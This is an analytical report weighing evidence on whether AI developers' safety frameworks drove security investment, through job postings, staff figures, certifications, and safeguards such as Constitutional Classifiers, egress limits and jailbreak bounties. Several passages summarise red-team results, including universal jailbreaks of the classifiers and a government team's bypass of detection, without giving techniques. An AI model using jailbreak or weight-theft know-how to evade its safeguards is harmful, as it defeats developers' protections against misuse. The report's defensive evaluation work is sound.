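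An increase in sales openings can lower security's share of all openings even if security has lost no priority. If sales jobs go from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings, all other jobs go from 83% to 69%. If security kept the same portion of the non-sales openings, its share of all openings would fall by about a sixth, for example from 10% to 8.3%. The simplest remedy is to calculate the share twice, once among all openings and once with sales left out.

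The rapid growth in sales hiring also strengthens the rival explanation that customer demand drove security investment. New sales staff bring in business customers, who send security questionnaires, and governments, which can be stricter. Denain and Hutcheson counted ten government sales jobs at Anthropic and ten at OpenAI. If security hiring rises a few months after sales hiring, customer demand is a plausible cause.

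They also caution that an opening is only a job a company is trying to fill, so a team with twenty openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. One listing might also produce one hire, ten hires or none. Unfilled jobs are a particular problem in security, where experienced people are scarce. Many open advertisements could mean that a company is investing heavily in security or that it keeps failing to recruit, and only the investment would make the model weights safer.

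Comparing companies is also difficult. Denain and Hutcheson found that Google DeepMind's advertisements reveal little about sales, because Google's existing sales organisation distributes its Gemini models. The same is probably true of security. DeepMind can draw on Google's security staff, so a count of its own advertisements would make it look less protected than a stand-alone company with the same defences.

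80,000 Hours, a careers charity, lists jobs it thinks could help reduce catastrophic risks. In early 2025, its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. Both companies had safety frameworks by May 2024, so if a framework reliably increased safety hiring, both should have advertised more safety-relevant jobs.

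The charity gave no numbers for either company, and it acknowledged that its judgements about which jobs to include are difficult and sometimes wrong. It had also become better at finding jobs, and the average number of AI roles it posted each month rose from 63 in 2023 to 105 in 2024. Better searching would tend to raise the count for every employer, which makes the fall at OpenAI slightly stronger evidence and the rise at Google DeepMind slightly weaker evidence.

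The skill tags on the charity's listings allow a comparison of security work. Between March 2023 and March 2026, information security was among the main skills for 45.5% of the Anthropic jobs it listed. For OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek combined, the figure was about 51%. Anthropic makes the strongest claim for its policy, yet security skills were no more common in its listings than in its competitors'. The comparison is crude, since the charity may list a wider range of jobs at companies it considers more safety-minded, and every extra research or policy job would lower Anthropic's percentage.

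### Difference-in-differences

A rising share at one company could reflect an industry-wide trend. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change at a company without a safety framework from the change at a company that adopted one. The figures below are invented.

| | Security share before | Security share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that adopts a framework | 6% | 10% | 4 points |
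| Company that does not | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 1 point |

The adopter's share rose by four percentage points, but the other company's rose by three without a framework, perhaps because thieves had become more interested in every developer's model weights. If the adopter's share would have risen by three points anyway, only one point of its increase could be due to the framework.

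This comparison relies on what economists call the parallel trends assumption, that the two companies' shares would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Nobody can observe this, but an assessor can check whether the shares moved together in the years before adoption. If the adopter's share was already rising a percentage point faster, the policy may have added nothing.

The answer also depends on how the assessor measures change. In proportional terms, the adopter's share grew by 67% and the other company's by 60%, so the gap looks even smaller. At a company with 400 openings, a single new team could raise the security share by one percentage point, since that takes only four extra advertisements.

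### What breaches do to hiring

*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to 1,435 firms that had suffered a data breach and 87,628 that never had. It examined whether companies respond to a breach by hiring people who can fix the weakness, or by hiring lawyers and public relations staff to manage the consequences. The study matched a register of US breaches to about 200 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2020.

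The researchers recorded whether each firm advertised at least one security job in each month. They then compared changes at breached firms with changes at firms without a breach, allowing for lasting differences between firms, general changes from year to year, and seasonal hiring in each industry. Breached firms became about two percentage points more likely to advertise a security job, and the effect was strongest three months after the announcement. Breaches of physical records, such as paper files, had no such effect. This is a useful check because a general expansion that happened to coincide with breaches should have increased security job advertising after those breaches too.

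The likelihood of advertising legal or public relations jobs rose by a similar amount. In the published version of the study, breached firms often recruited public relations staff before security staff. At an AI developer, a burst of communications and legal hiring just before a burst of security hiring would therefore point to an incident, because a safety framework offers no reason to hire a press officer.

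A simple before-and-after comparison would have greatly exaggerated the effect of a breach on security job postings. The average firm posted 31% more security jobs in the six months after a breach than in the six months before, but it also posted 26% more jobs overall, so most of the apparent response was ordinary growth. The same could easily be true of an AI company whose security advertisements jump in the year after it adopts a framework.

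The average response also cost little. The published version estimated it at an extra $61,961 a year in wages for security, public relations and legal staff combined, less than a fifth of the lowest salary Anthropic offered its head of security risk. An average firm's response to an average breach is therefore too small to explain a large and lasting expansion of a security team. But a frontier developer has far more to lose than an average firm and might react much more strongly.

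When a breach drew heavy news coverage and many web searches, firms in the study shifted their hiring towards security and away from law and public relations. This gives some support to the idea behind public safety goals, because in Karnofsky's account of the RSP, embarrassment also moves staff towards neglected work. But the firms in the study faced attention after real harm to their customers, which is much more embarrassing than missing a self-imposed deadline.

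Job advertisements also leave out work that a firm gives to contractors. Bana and colleagues expect this omission to make their estimates too low. It matters at least as much for AI developers, which can buy specialist help while leaving little public record.

### What penalties do to hiring

A safety framework is supposed to produce investment before anything goes wrong, so research on rules and penalties is a closer comparison than research on breaches. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, studied the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law. A 2015 reform made it easier for the regulator to issue fines by removing a requirement to prove substantial damage and distress. A 2018 act raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever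 is greater.

The law applied to every industry, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they used more than 5,000 of the regulator's actions, ranging from advice to fines, to work out which industries it dealt with most. They then compared these heavily exposed industries with lightly exposed ones within each of 228 local labour markets, before and after each change in the law.

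In the heavily exposed industries, the share of advertisements asking for cybersecurity skills rose by an estimated 26% between 2016 and 2018, and by up to 52% in 2019 and 2020. A separate analysis of more than 4,000 firms found increases of 37% and up to 73% for the same periods. These are proportional changes, so a 52% rise would increase a 2% share to about 3%.

The increase came from firms that relied heavily on data. Other firms showed no significant change, as one would expect if the law caused the increase. Firms with plenty of cash also responded much more than firms with little, which makes it harder to attribute hiring to safety frameworks at AI developers that raise billions of dollars while those frameworks are taking effect. Hiring may require both money and a rule, in which case it can't be clearly attributed to just one of them.

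The penalties increased security hiring, but in heavily exposed industries they also lowered the entry rate of new firms by up to 12% and raised the closure rate of existing firms by up to 13%.

The UK results make it more believable that a rule can change security hiring and that the change can be seen in job advertisements. They are much weaker evidence about voluntary policies, because no regulator fines a developer £17.5 million for falling short of a framework it wrote itself, and a developer that finds its framework too demanding can revise it.

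### Using the method on AI developers

Bana and colleagues studied breaches on many different dates, so a hidden cause would have misled them only if it had coincided with hundreds of those breaches. A study of frontier developers would cover only a handful of companies. The effect of Anthropic's RSP would be hard to separate from the effects of anything else that happened to the company in the autumn of 2023, such as the arrival of a new investor or a new head of security.

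There is also no clean comparison group. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within eight months of Anthropic. Meta had no framework in 2023 but had made the same White House commitments on weight security as the others. If companies without a framework copied Anthropic's practices to keep up, their security shares would rise too, and subtracting that rise from Anthropic's would hide part of the RSP's effect.

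The UK study suggests a better design. Within one company, the RSP is much more relevant to some security jobs than to others, so an assessor could compare advertisements for work it emphasises, such as protecting weights, with advertisements for ordinary work, such as securing office networks. If the number of advertisements for the first kind rises faster as a model nears a threshold, company growth and fundraising are poor explanations, because they should increase both kinds. The threat of theft would still be a good explanation, because thieves are more interested in weights than in the office network.

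This comparison can also mislead if weight protection grows at the expense of other security work, as Karnofsky fears it did at Anthropic. If a company moves five planned hires from ordinary security to weight protection, the gap between the two groups widens by ten, even though total hiring is unchanged. The assessor should therefore report the combined total alongside the gap.

Nobody appears to have published a time series of security and safeguard job advertisements for any frontier developer. Anthropic's would be the easiest to build, because its job records show when each advertisement was first published and some advertisements mention its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) by name. The most useful period to cover would be from before September 2023 to July 2025, but archived copies of the careers page from the early part of that period are probably incomplete.

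### The 8% figure

Unlike job advertisements, staff numbers count only people who were actually hired, but companies publish very few of these numbers. The best-known figure for security is from May 2024, when Anthropic said that around 8% of its employees were working on "security-adjacent areas".

Anthropic did not define the phrase. It certainly covers the engineers who defend the company's systems, but it might also cover IT support, compliance staff, guards, and researchers who spend part of the week on access controls. In the same document, Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 security would change every aspect of employees' daily workflows, so a broad definition could include many people, while a strict one might have given half the number.

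The figure also lacks a baseline. Anthropic described a "surge of effort," which implies that the share had been lower, but it could have risen from 7% or from 2%.

A later figure would help only if it came with the total number of staff. If a company grew from 500 employees, 8% of them in security, to 2,500 employees, 6% of them in security, its security team would grow from 40 people to 150 while the team's share of staff fell by a quarter. The company could then say it had nearly quadrupled the team and a critic could say it had let security slip as a priority, and both would be telling the truth.

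Anthropic's actual growth has been even faster. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the company had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. If it had no more than 940 in May 2024, then the 8% in security was at most 75 people. Since 75 people would be 1.4% of the staff in September 2026, Anthropic has more people in security than it had in 2024 unless the share has fallen to about that level or lower. This would be true whether or not the RSP had any effect.

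| Security share in September 2026 (hypothetical) | Security staff | Compared with 75 in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 424 | 5.7 times as many |
| 4% | 212 | 2.8 times as many |
| 1.4% | 74 | About the same |

Growth alone could produce the top row if security expanded in step with the rest of the company. It might well produce a lower row, because a company that grows fivefold largely by hiring salespeople does not need five times as many people to guard its weights. A share well above 8% would be harder to attribute to growth, but it could still reflect the models' increasing value to attackers, as Anthropic predicted in 2024.

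Anthropic does not appear to have repeated or updated the 8% figure in its later accounts of the policy. Another possible source, available since October 2026, is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The 5,300 figure is the staff total from that filing. EconoTimes' summary of the filing does not separate security staff from other staff.

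The summary does give personnel spending, which was $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% from a year earlier. Anthropic attributed a $1.9 billion rise in share-based pay and a $510 million rise in cash pay to its larger workforce. But personnel spending grew almost sixfold in one year, while the workforce took 21 months to grow about as much, so the cost per employee must have risen too. A figure for security salaries could likewise rise steeply without any change in the number of people protecting the weights.

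Payroll figures would also leave out much of the cost of safeguards, because running classifiers on customers' conversations takes computing power. A company could double its spending on these checks without hiring anyone. EconoTimes reported $8.945 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the same six months, but again only as a single total.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published any figure comparable to Anthropic's 8%. A company-wide figure would be of little use for Google, Meta or xAI anyway, because most security staff at Google and Meta protect products such as email, advertising and social networks, and xAI now belongs to a rocket company that has its own secrets to protect. An outsider would need to know how many people protect the models, and how many did so before the framework existed.

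## Safeguards built and bug bounties

A finished safeguard can be better evidence than a hiring figure of whether a policy drove the investment. Outsiders can compare its design with what the policy called for, what customers usually want, and what a competent security team would have built anyway. Few customers, for example, would ask for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. A new security engineer, by contrast, might spend a single week on work that serves the policy, customers, and ordinary security.

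Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published alongside Claude Opus 4, describes the main ASL-3 protections and reprints the parts of the RSP that called for them, so the two can be compared. The RSP's wording is mostly general and specifies few controls. It required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability and highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal model weights.

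| Protection | What the policy asked for | Who else would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with weapons | Resistance to misuse, with no mention of classifiers | Governments, and a company worried about its reputation |
| Egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave | Protection of weights, with no mention of egress limits | Any developer with secret weights |
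| Allowlisting, which lets staff machines run only approved software | Allowlisting, by name | Most careful security teams |
| A second person's approval for access to weights | Access management in general | Most careful security teams |

Allowlisting matches the policy's wording exactly, but this is weak evidence that the policy prompted it, since many security teams use allowlisting. For details of the approval system, Anthropic refers readers to a post from July 2023, two months before the first RSP. The policy therefore cannot have given Anthropic the idea, though it may have helped to get the system finished.

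The security standard also says Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to need roughly 5–10% of employees. In May 2025 the company reported 5.2% in "security and security-adjacent roles", down from 8% a year earlier, though the number of people may still have risen because the company was growing fast. A sceptic could cite this drop of about a third, in the year when Anthropic was preparing for ASL-3, as evidence that the policy did not drive investment. But the share might have fallen below 5% if the policy had not set a range.

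### Classifiers that block help with weapons

Constitutional Classifiers are language models. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of what the classifiers should allow and block, and another model uses it to invent a large number of examples for training them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the method, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas.

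*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, in which 405 people were invited to attack a prototype. They were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. The 183 who actively took part spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

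The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it automatically with 10,000 attacks, of which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. This version needed 23.7% more computing power than an unguarded model. It also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could have been chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the earlier version, not the one with this modest overhead.

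In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers covering chemical weapons. It held for five days before four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each. It also says that the classifiers Anthropic put into service were smaller than those tested and might be easier to defeat. Automated tests were more encouraging, with the version prepared for release blocking 98.3% of a collection of attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for a previous system.

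The extra computing that classifiers require has since fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of about 1% for a newer design, in which a check that uses very little computing screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The design refused 0.05% of harmless requests, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original. But in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that their own version of the older system refused 0.073% of real traffic, so by that measure refusals fell by about a third.

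The evidence that the newer system is harder to break is also weaker than it first appears. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the newer one. If the two systems were equally strong, testers would find between three and four weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average. They would also have about a 12% chance of finding one or none, according to a simple calculation that treats every attempt as independent.

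Anthropic described the extra computing required by the classifiers it launched with Opus 4 only as moderate. Once that overhead had fallen to about 1%, keeping the classifiers took much less commitment than introducing them. The decision to introduce them in May 2025 is therefore better evidence of what the policy changed than anything Anthropic has done with them since.

Neither fear of theft nor customer demand explains the classifiers well. Company growth explains how Anthropic could afford them, but not why it chose them.

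The coverage of the ASL-3 safeguards also fits the policy closely. At launch they addressed only biological weapons, and Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4, the model for which it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, was not close to the threshold and stayed under ASL-2. If Anthropic had mainly been worried about bad publicity, it would have had reason to protect both models.

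Before the launch, Sharma and colleagues also stated on the first page of their paper that they did the work as part of Anthropic's RSP commitments. That was months before Anthropic applied ASL-3 to any model, and a year before it told the public that the policy had worked as a forcing function. Their statement is still the company's own account, as is Karnofsky's view that the policy caused the work, but it was not written with hindsight.

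Two doubts remain about how far the policy drove these safeguards. First, the policy set a standard but let staff choose how to meet it and how strictly to judge whether they had. Anthropic acknowledges that readers could reasonably interpret the standard in several ways, and it chose a mostly qualitative reading that requires "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. Many different safeguards could have met that requirement. Second, the people who wrote the policy worry about biological weapons and might have built the classifiers without it.

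An assessor might put the chance of such classifiers appearing by May 2025 at 0.7 if the policy drove safeguard investment and 0.3 if it did not. If the assessor started out 50% confident that the policy drove the investment, seeing the classifiers appear would raise that to 70%. Someone who thinks the company's leaders would probably have built the classifiers anyway, out of conviction, could use 0.5 instead of 0.3 and would end at 58%.

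Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2025 systems also used a lightweight filter to pick out conversations for closer checking. This shows that a developer could reach a similar design without Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI had its own framework with a High threshold for biology, so its filter does not show what a developer would build without any such framework.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to receive that rating, and as a result delayed full access for outside software developers. The company also reserved some sensitive uses for vetted security professionals. Delaying access gives up sales, at least temporarily, so customer demand is again a poor explanation for the decision.

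### Limits on how fast data can leave

Egress bandwidth controls work because model weights are much larger than most data a thief might want. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but a trillion weights stored at one byte each would fill a terabyte. The times below are calculated for a thief who could use all of the permitted bandwidth.

| Limit on outgoing data | One terabyte of weights | One gigabyte of documents |
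|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Less than a second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 2 hours 13 minutes |

At the lowest limit, a security team would have three months to notice someone taking the weights but only about two hours to notice someone taking the documents. The control therefore does little to protect customer records or written research ideas. It also works only if someone is monitoring, because a patient thief can stay under any limit that allows ordinary work.

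In May 2025, Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary. It expected to lower them until an attacker who had already broken in would have great difficulty removing the model weights unnoticed. Anthropic's list of controls required of other companies that host its models does not include egress limits, though the list may be incomplete.

Customer demand is a weak explanation for egress limits, since a business customer mainly wants to know that its own data is safe. Routine security practice is not a much better explanation, because Anthropic singled out egress limits as more specific to protecting weights, while it described several of its other main ASL-3 controls as following the example of security-conscious organisations.

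However, fear of theft is enough to explain the egress limits. The ASL-3 standard never mentions such limits, so its wording doesn't help determine whether the policy or fear of theft led to them. There is an indirect link, since the standard required Anthropic to follow existing guidance on securing weights where appropriate and named RAND's report, which includes hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4. But a developer without a safety policy could find the same guidance by reading RAND's report.

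Anthropic wrote that building these limits was a "forcing function" that made it learn how data was leaving its systems, and that this improved its ability to detect attacks. This benefit isn't evidence of why Anthropic started work on the control.

Karnofsky, who was in a position to know, credits the RSP with the extra effort on egress limits. Without his testimony, the limits would be weak evidence that the policy mattered, because they are only slightly more likely if it did than if it did not. If those probabilities were 0.5 and 0.4, for example, observing the limits would raise the probability that the policy mattered from 50% to 56%.

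### Two kinds of bug bounty

Most bug bounties pay for flaws in software, such as a mistake that lets one user read another's files. Technology companies ran them long before safety frameworks existed. Jailbreak bounties, which pay people to get past a model's safeguards, are much less common. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that developers' bounties had not previously focused on jailbreaks and that many specifically excluded them.

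Anthropic's software bug bounty rules, as published in May 2026, exclude jailbreaks and give a separate address for reporting them. They also exclude physical break-ins, tricking employees and any compromise involving an insider. Someone could steal model weights in any of these three ways, so even a very successful software bounty is limited evidence about weight security.

| Programme | Started | Company's framework | Top payment | Who can take part |
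|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, software | April 2023 | December 2023 | $20,000, then $100,000 from March 2025 | Anyone |
| Google, AI products (jailbreaks excluded) | October 2023 | May 2024 | $30,000 under the October 2025 rules | Anyone |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks of new safeguards | August 2024 | September 2023 | $15,000, later $35,000 | Invited researchers |
| OpenAI, jailbreaks on biology and chemistry | July 2025 | December 2023 | $25,000 | Approved applicants |

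OpenAI opened its software bug bounty eight months before it published its safety framework, and Google extended its existing bounty to generative AI seven months before it published its own. Neither framework can have caused these programmes, although both companies may already have been drafting their frameworks. Google's extension also came three months after the White House commitments, in which companies promised bounties.

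The jailbreak bounties fit the frameworks better, with equally close timing at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI announced its programme when it launched ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High in biology. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of the classifiers it was preparing for ASL-3. That round ended on 18 May, and Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Opus 4 four days later.

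The origin of Anthropic's programme is less clear. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic's August 2024 announcement, says the company already ran an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. It links the expansion to the White House commitments and a G7 code of conduct but does not mention the RSP. Five months later the classifier paper, which relied on a bounty with the same top prize, credited the RSP. Anthropic may have had both reasons from the start, but an outsider who read only the August announcement would have classed the bounty as a response to governments.

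Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, published in May 2025, requires a bounty for universal jailbreaks even under ASL-2. The expanded bounty programme was already nine months old by then, so an assessor would need to find the earliest version with this requirement before treating the match between policy and programme as evidence that the policy drove the investment.

Anthropic has published the most about its bug bounty results, including hours of testing, numbers of successful attacks and some payments. Google said in October 2025 that it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products over two years. OpenAI required participants in its biology bounty to sign a confidentiality agreement, which makes sense for information about weapons but leaves outsiders with little to assess.

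### What payouts and report counts fail to show

A company may receive many reports because its software is poor or because its generous bounty attracts good researchers. The total also depends on the bounty's rules and on whether reporting programmes merge. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, makes a single payment for several flaws with one underlying cause, and may close unproven reports written with AI. In May 2026 it closed an older reporting programme and sent its users to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026), so the bounty's count could have jumped that month without any change in the software or in Anthropic's effort.

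Bounty payments are a poor measure of investment because they are small. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four winners of its February 2025 challenge, less than a sixth of the lowest salary it offered its head of security risk. The staff who run a bounty and fix the reported flaws probably cost far more than the prizes, but no company in the table publishes that cost.

A developer pays the maximum bounty it advertises only if somebody wins it. In 2025 Anthropic offered bounties of $1,500 to $26,000, and calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to win the top prize would earn $520 an hour. But testers who fail earn nothing. If ten testers each spent 50 hours and only one won the top prize, they would average $52 an hour, which may be too little to attract the best testers.

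Raising the maximum payment does not necessarily make a bounty more generous either. When Anthropic increased its maximum to $35,000, it also reduced the rewards for jailbreaks that worked on fewer questions, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so the typical payment could have fallen. Anthropic has said it might pay more if universal jailbreaks were selling for more than its prizes or if too few people were taking part, so a higher maximum could also be a sign of either problem.

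If nobody wins a bounty's top prize, the safeguards may be strong, or the most capable attackers may not have taken part. Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate version of the newer classifiers, and no bounty participant found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in full detail. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

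Government testers have had similar success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with the American and British government bodies that test AI models. The testers developed a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's usual detection, and the company restructured its safeguards in response instead of only fixing that weakness. A count of bounty reports would not include this work, although it led to more work on the safeguards than most bounty reports do.

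### Automated testing and a shrinking bounty

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. The company had only moderate confidence of success. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals it has finished or changed, records that it completed this one on 6 October 2026.

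Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for 24 question-classifier pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

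This result is striking, even though the 24 pairs are not independent tests. The same questions recur for each generation, and successive classifiers probably share weaknesses. It is also unclear from the published summary whether a single method worked on all eight questions, as a universal jailbreak must. The comparison also did not include the experts and government testers who had previously found things that bounty participants missed. Anthropic has promised a fuller account.

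Given this result, outsiders should not assume that a smaller bounty means less testing. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still considered regular human testing essential. But if a machine can now do better in two days than months of bounty submissions, Anthropic could reasonably invite fewer people, run shorter rounds or pay out less. Payments would fall and reports would become rare, even though the classifiers were being tested more thoroughly than before.

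Suppose an assessor sees a jailbreak bounty shrink by half and wants to know whether the company is still investing in testing as much as before. Before strong automated testing was available, the chance of such a cut might have been 0.1 at a company that had kept up its investment and 0.7 at one that had not. An assessor who was 50% confident that the company had kept up its investment would have dropped to about 13% after seeing the cut. With a strong automated system available, the chance of a cut at a company that had kept up its investment might rise to 0.5. If the other chance stayed at 0.7, the assessor's confidence would drop only to about 42%.

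So far this applies only to Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons. A smaller software bounty would need a different explanation, because the October comparison did not test software. Anthropic still lists bug bounties among the methods it plans to use to maintain its ASL-3 protections, although it says the specific tools may change.

If the jailbreak bounty shrinks, results from outside testers could help show why. If government testers or independent experts need more hours to break each new generation of classifiers, the bounty probably shrank because testing improved. If they succeed more quickly while Anthropic publishes less about its automated system, a cut in investment is the more likely explanation.

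## Certifications, scorecards and outside security reviews

Job advertisements, staff figures and descriptions of safeguards mostly come from the developers. Auditors, academics, ratings groups and security researchers can provide outside assessments, but the value of these depends on what the assessors examined. For example, an auditor may test a hundred controls without examining the machines that hold the model weights, and an academic who has read every public document may not have inspected any controls.

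Even a perfect inspection would show only how well a company protects itself today. To link that protection to a safety policy, an outsider also needs to know when the company built it and who was asking for it.

### What the main certificates attest

An independent accountant writes a SOC 2 report under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company had suitably designed controls on a particular date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. Suppose a company requires two people to approve access to a sensitive system. For Type I, the accountant might read the rule and look at the approval software. For Type II, the accountant would also check a sample of past requests to see whether two people had approved each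 one.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate attests that the company has a working process for finding security risks and choosing controls to deal with them. It lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. ISO 42001, published in December 2023, takes the same approach to the risks of developing or using AI. FedRAMP, the US approval scheme for cloud services, sets stricter requirements for services that handle more sensitive data.

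| Document | What it attests | Who sets the scope | Where to look for model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Suitable design of controls on one date | The company | The description of the system, and the list of suppliers left out |
| SOC 2 Type II | Suitable design, and controls that worked over a period | The company | The same places, plus the auditor's tests and the failures found |
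| ISO 27001 | A working process for managing security risks | The company, subject to the certifier's review | The scope line on the certificate, and the list of controls the company chose |
| ISO 42001 | A working process for managing AI risks | The company, subject to the certifier's review | The scope line, though the standard is not mainly about theft |
| FedRAMP | Federal security controls around a cloud service | The company proposes a boundary and the government reviews it | The boundary diagram |

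The scope matters because an AI developer keeps copies of its weights in more than one place, and a thief, who needs only one copy, will look for the worst-protected one. There are copies on the servers that run models for customers and on the computing clusters where researchers train and test models. A SOC 2 report on a company's business products should cover the customer-facing servers, although the auditor may have concentrated on customers' data. The report could easily leave out the research clusters, which hold the newest models and which many more employees need to use.

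Companies often publish their ISO 27001 certificates, so an outsider can start with the scope line. If it lists only products, that suggests the audit covered just the customer-facing side, while a mention of model training or research systems suggests it covered more. The SOC 2 report has more detail, but companies usually release it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. A reader with access can check whether the system description includes the systems that store model weights, and whether any of the auditor's tests covered access to them.

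It also matters how the auditor treated cloud providers, which a badge on a company's trust page doesn't show. Under the "carve-out" method, the auditor leaves a supplier's controls out of the examination. Frontier developers rent much of their computing power, so a carve-out can leave the physical security of the machines holding the weights out of the report. The customer would have to read the cloud provider's own SOC 2 report to fill the gap.

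A company can also have a certificate that covers the right systems and still suffer a serious breach. The American retailer Target said it had been certified as meeting the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013. Thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it that November and December. The breach shows how little a certificate guarantees, even when it concerns the kind of data thieves want. It does not prove that the assessor did a bad job, since a company can change after an assessment and an attacker can find something the standard does not cover.

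### Why customers explain most certificates

Some well-known certificates came too early for safety frameworks to have caused them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 and advertised it as SOC 2 compliant, four months before publishing its Preparedness Framework. Google obtained ISO 27001 certification for its business office software in 2012, twelve years before Google DeepMind had a framework. Both products were for business customers, as one would expect if customer demand were the cause.

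Anthropic's advertisement for a head of security risk fits the same pattern, since it mentioned SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP but not the RSP. Selling to a bank or a government department without them is slow and sometimes impossible. A company that wants those customers will therefore pay for the audits whatever its leaders think about catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's ISO 42001 certification, announced in January 2025, is slightly harder to judge. The standard is about managing AI responsibly, and Anthropic was preparing for ASL-3 at the time. But customers had begun asking suppliers how they managed AI, the EU had already passed its AI Act, and a company can get the certificate without committing to any particular protection for its model weights.

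An assessor might estimate that a frontier developer has a 95% chance of holding the usual certificates if its safety policy drove security investment, and a 90% chance if it did not. Finding the certificates would then raise a 50% starting belief that the policy drove investment to only 51%. A certificate would be much better evidence if its scope specifically included the storage of unreleased weights and the company first obtained it as a model approached a threshold, because few customers would ask for such a certificate.

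### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Auditors see a company's controls but usually cannot publish what they find, while academics can publish but cannot see the controls. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their 2023 promises to the White House, and had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which required 480 separate decisions across the sixteen companies. They searched company documents by hand and with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

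Three of the indicators covered whether each company had cybersecurity practices for its model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Sixteen companies received 48 scores on these indicators, so the average of 17% corresponds to eight positive scores. Eleven companies had none, so Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI shared all eight, out of a possible fifteen.

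That is 53% for the five companies, the same as the average for all sixteen across every commitment. The very low figure for weight security therefore comes largely from the other eleven, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment is a poor fit for some signatories that largely do not develop models. Weight security was still a weak area for the leading five, since each scored at least 60% overall.

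A table in another version of the study gives an average of 23% instead of 17%. Eleven positive scores out of 48 would produce 23%, so different judgements on only three decisions would account for the gap. The conference version uses 17% in both its abstract and its findings, so that figure is safer to quote. Neither figure is very precise, though, because each decision moves the average by two percentage points.

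A zero in this study means missing disclosure, which is easy to mistake for missing security. Anthropic, for example, described more than 100 security controls in May 2025, five months after the study's cut-off date. Anyone who repeated the scoring that June would have given Anthropic a higher score because it had published much more evidence, regardless of when it built the controls.

Disclosure scores create a bias in favour of safety policies. A policy that requires a company to describe its protections publicly will raise the company's score even if it has no effect on the protections. An assessor who compared scores before and after the policy could mistake better disclosure for better security.

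The overall scores do not match the strength of the companies' claims, either. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, although Anthropic claims more for its policy. This is only slight evidence against Anthropic's claim, because the White House commitments cover many things besides security. xAI was not among the sixteen companies scored.

### The AI Safety Index

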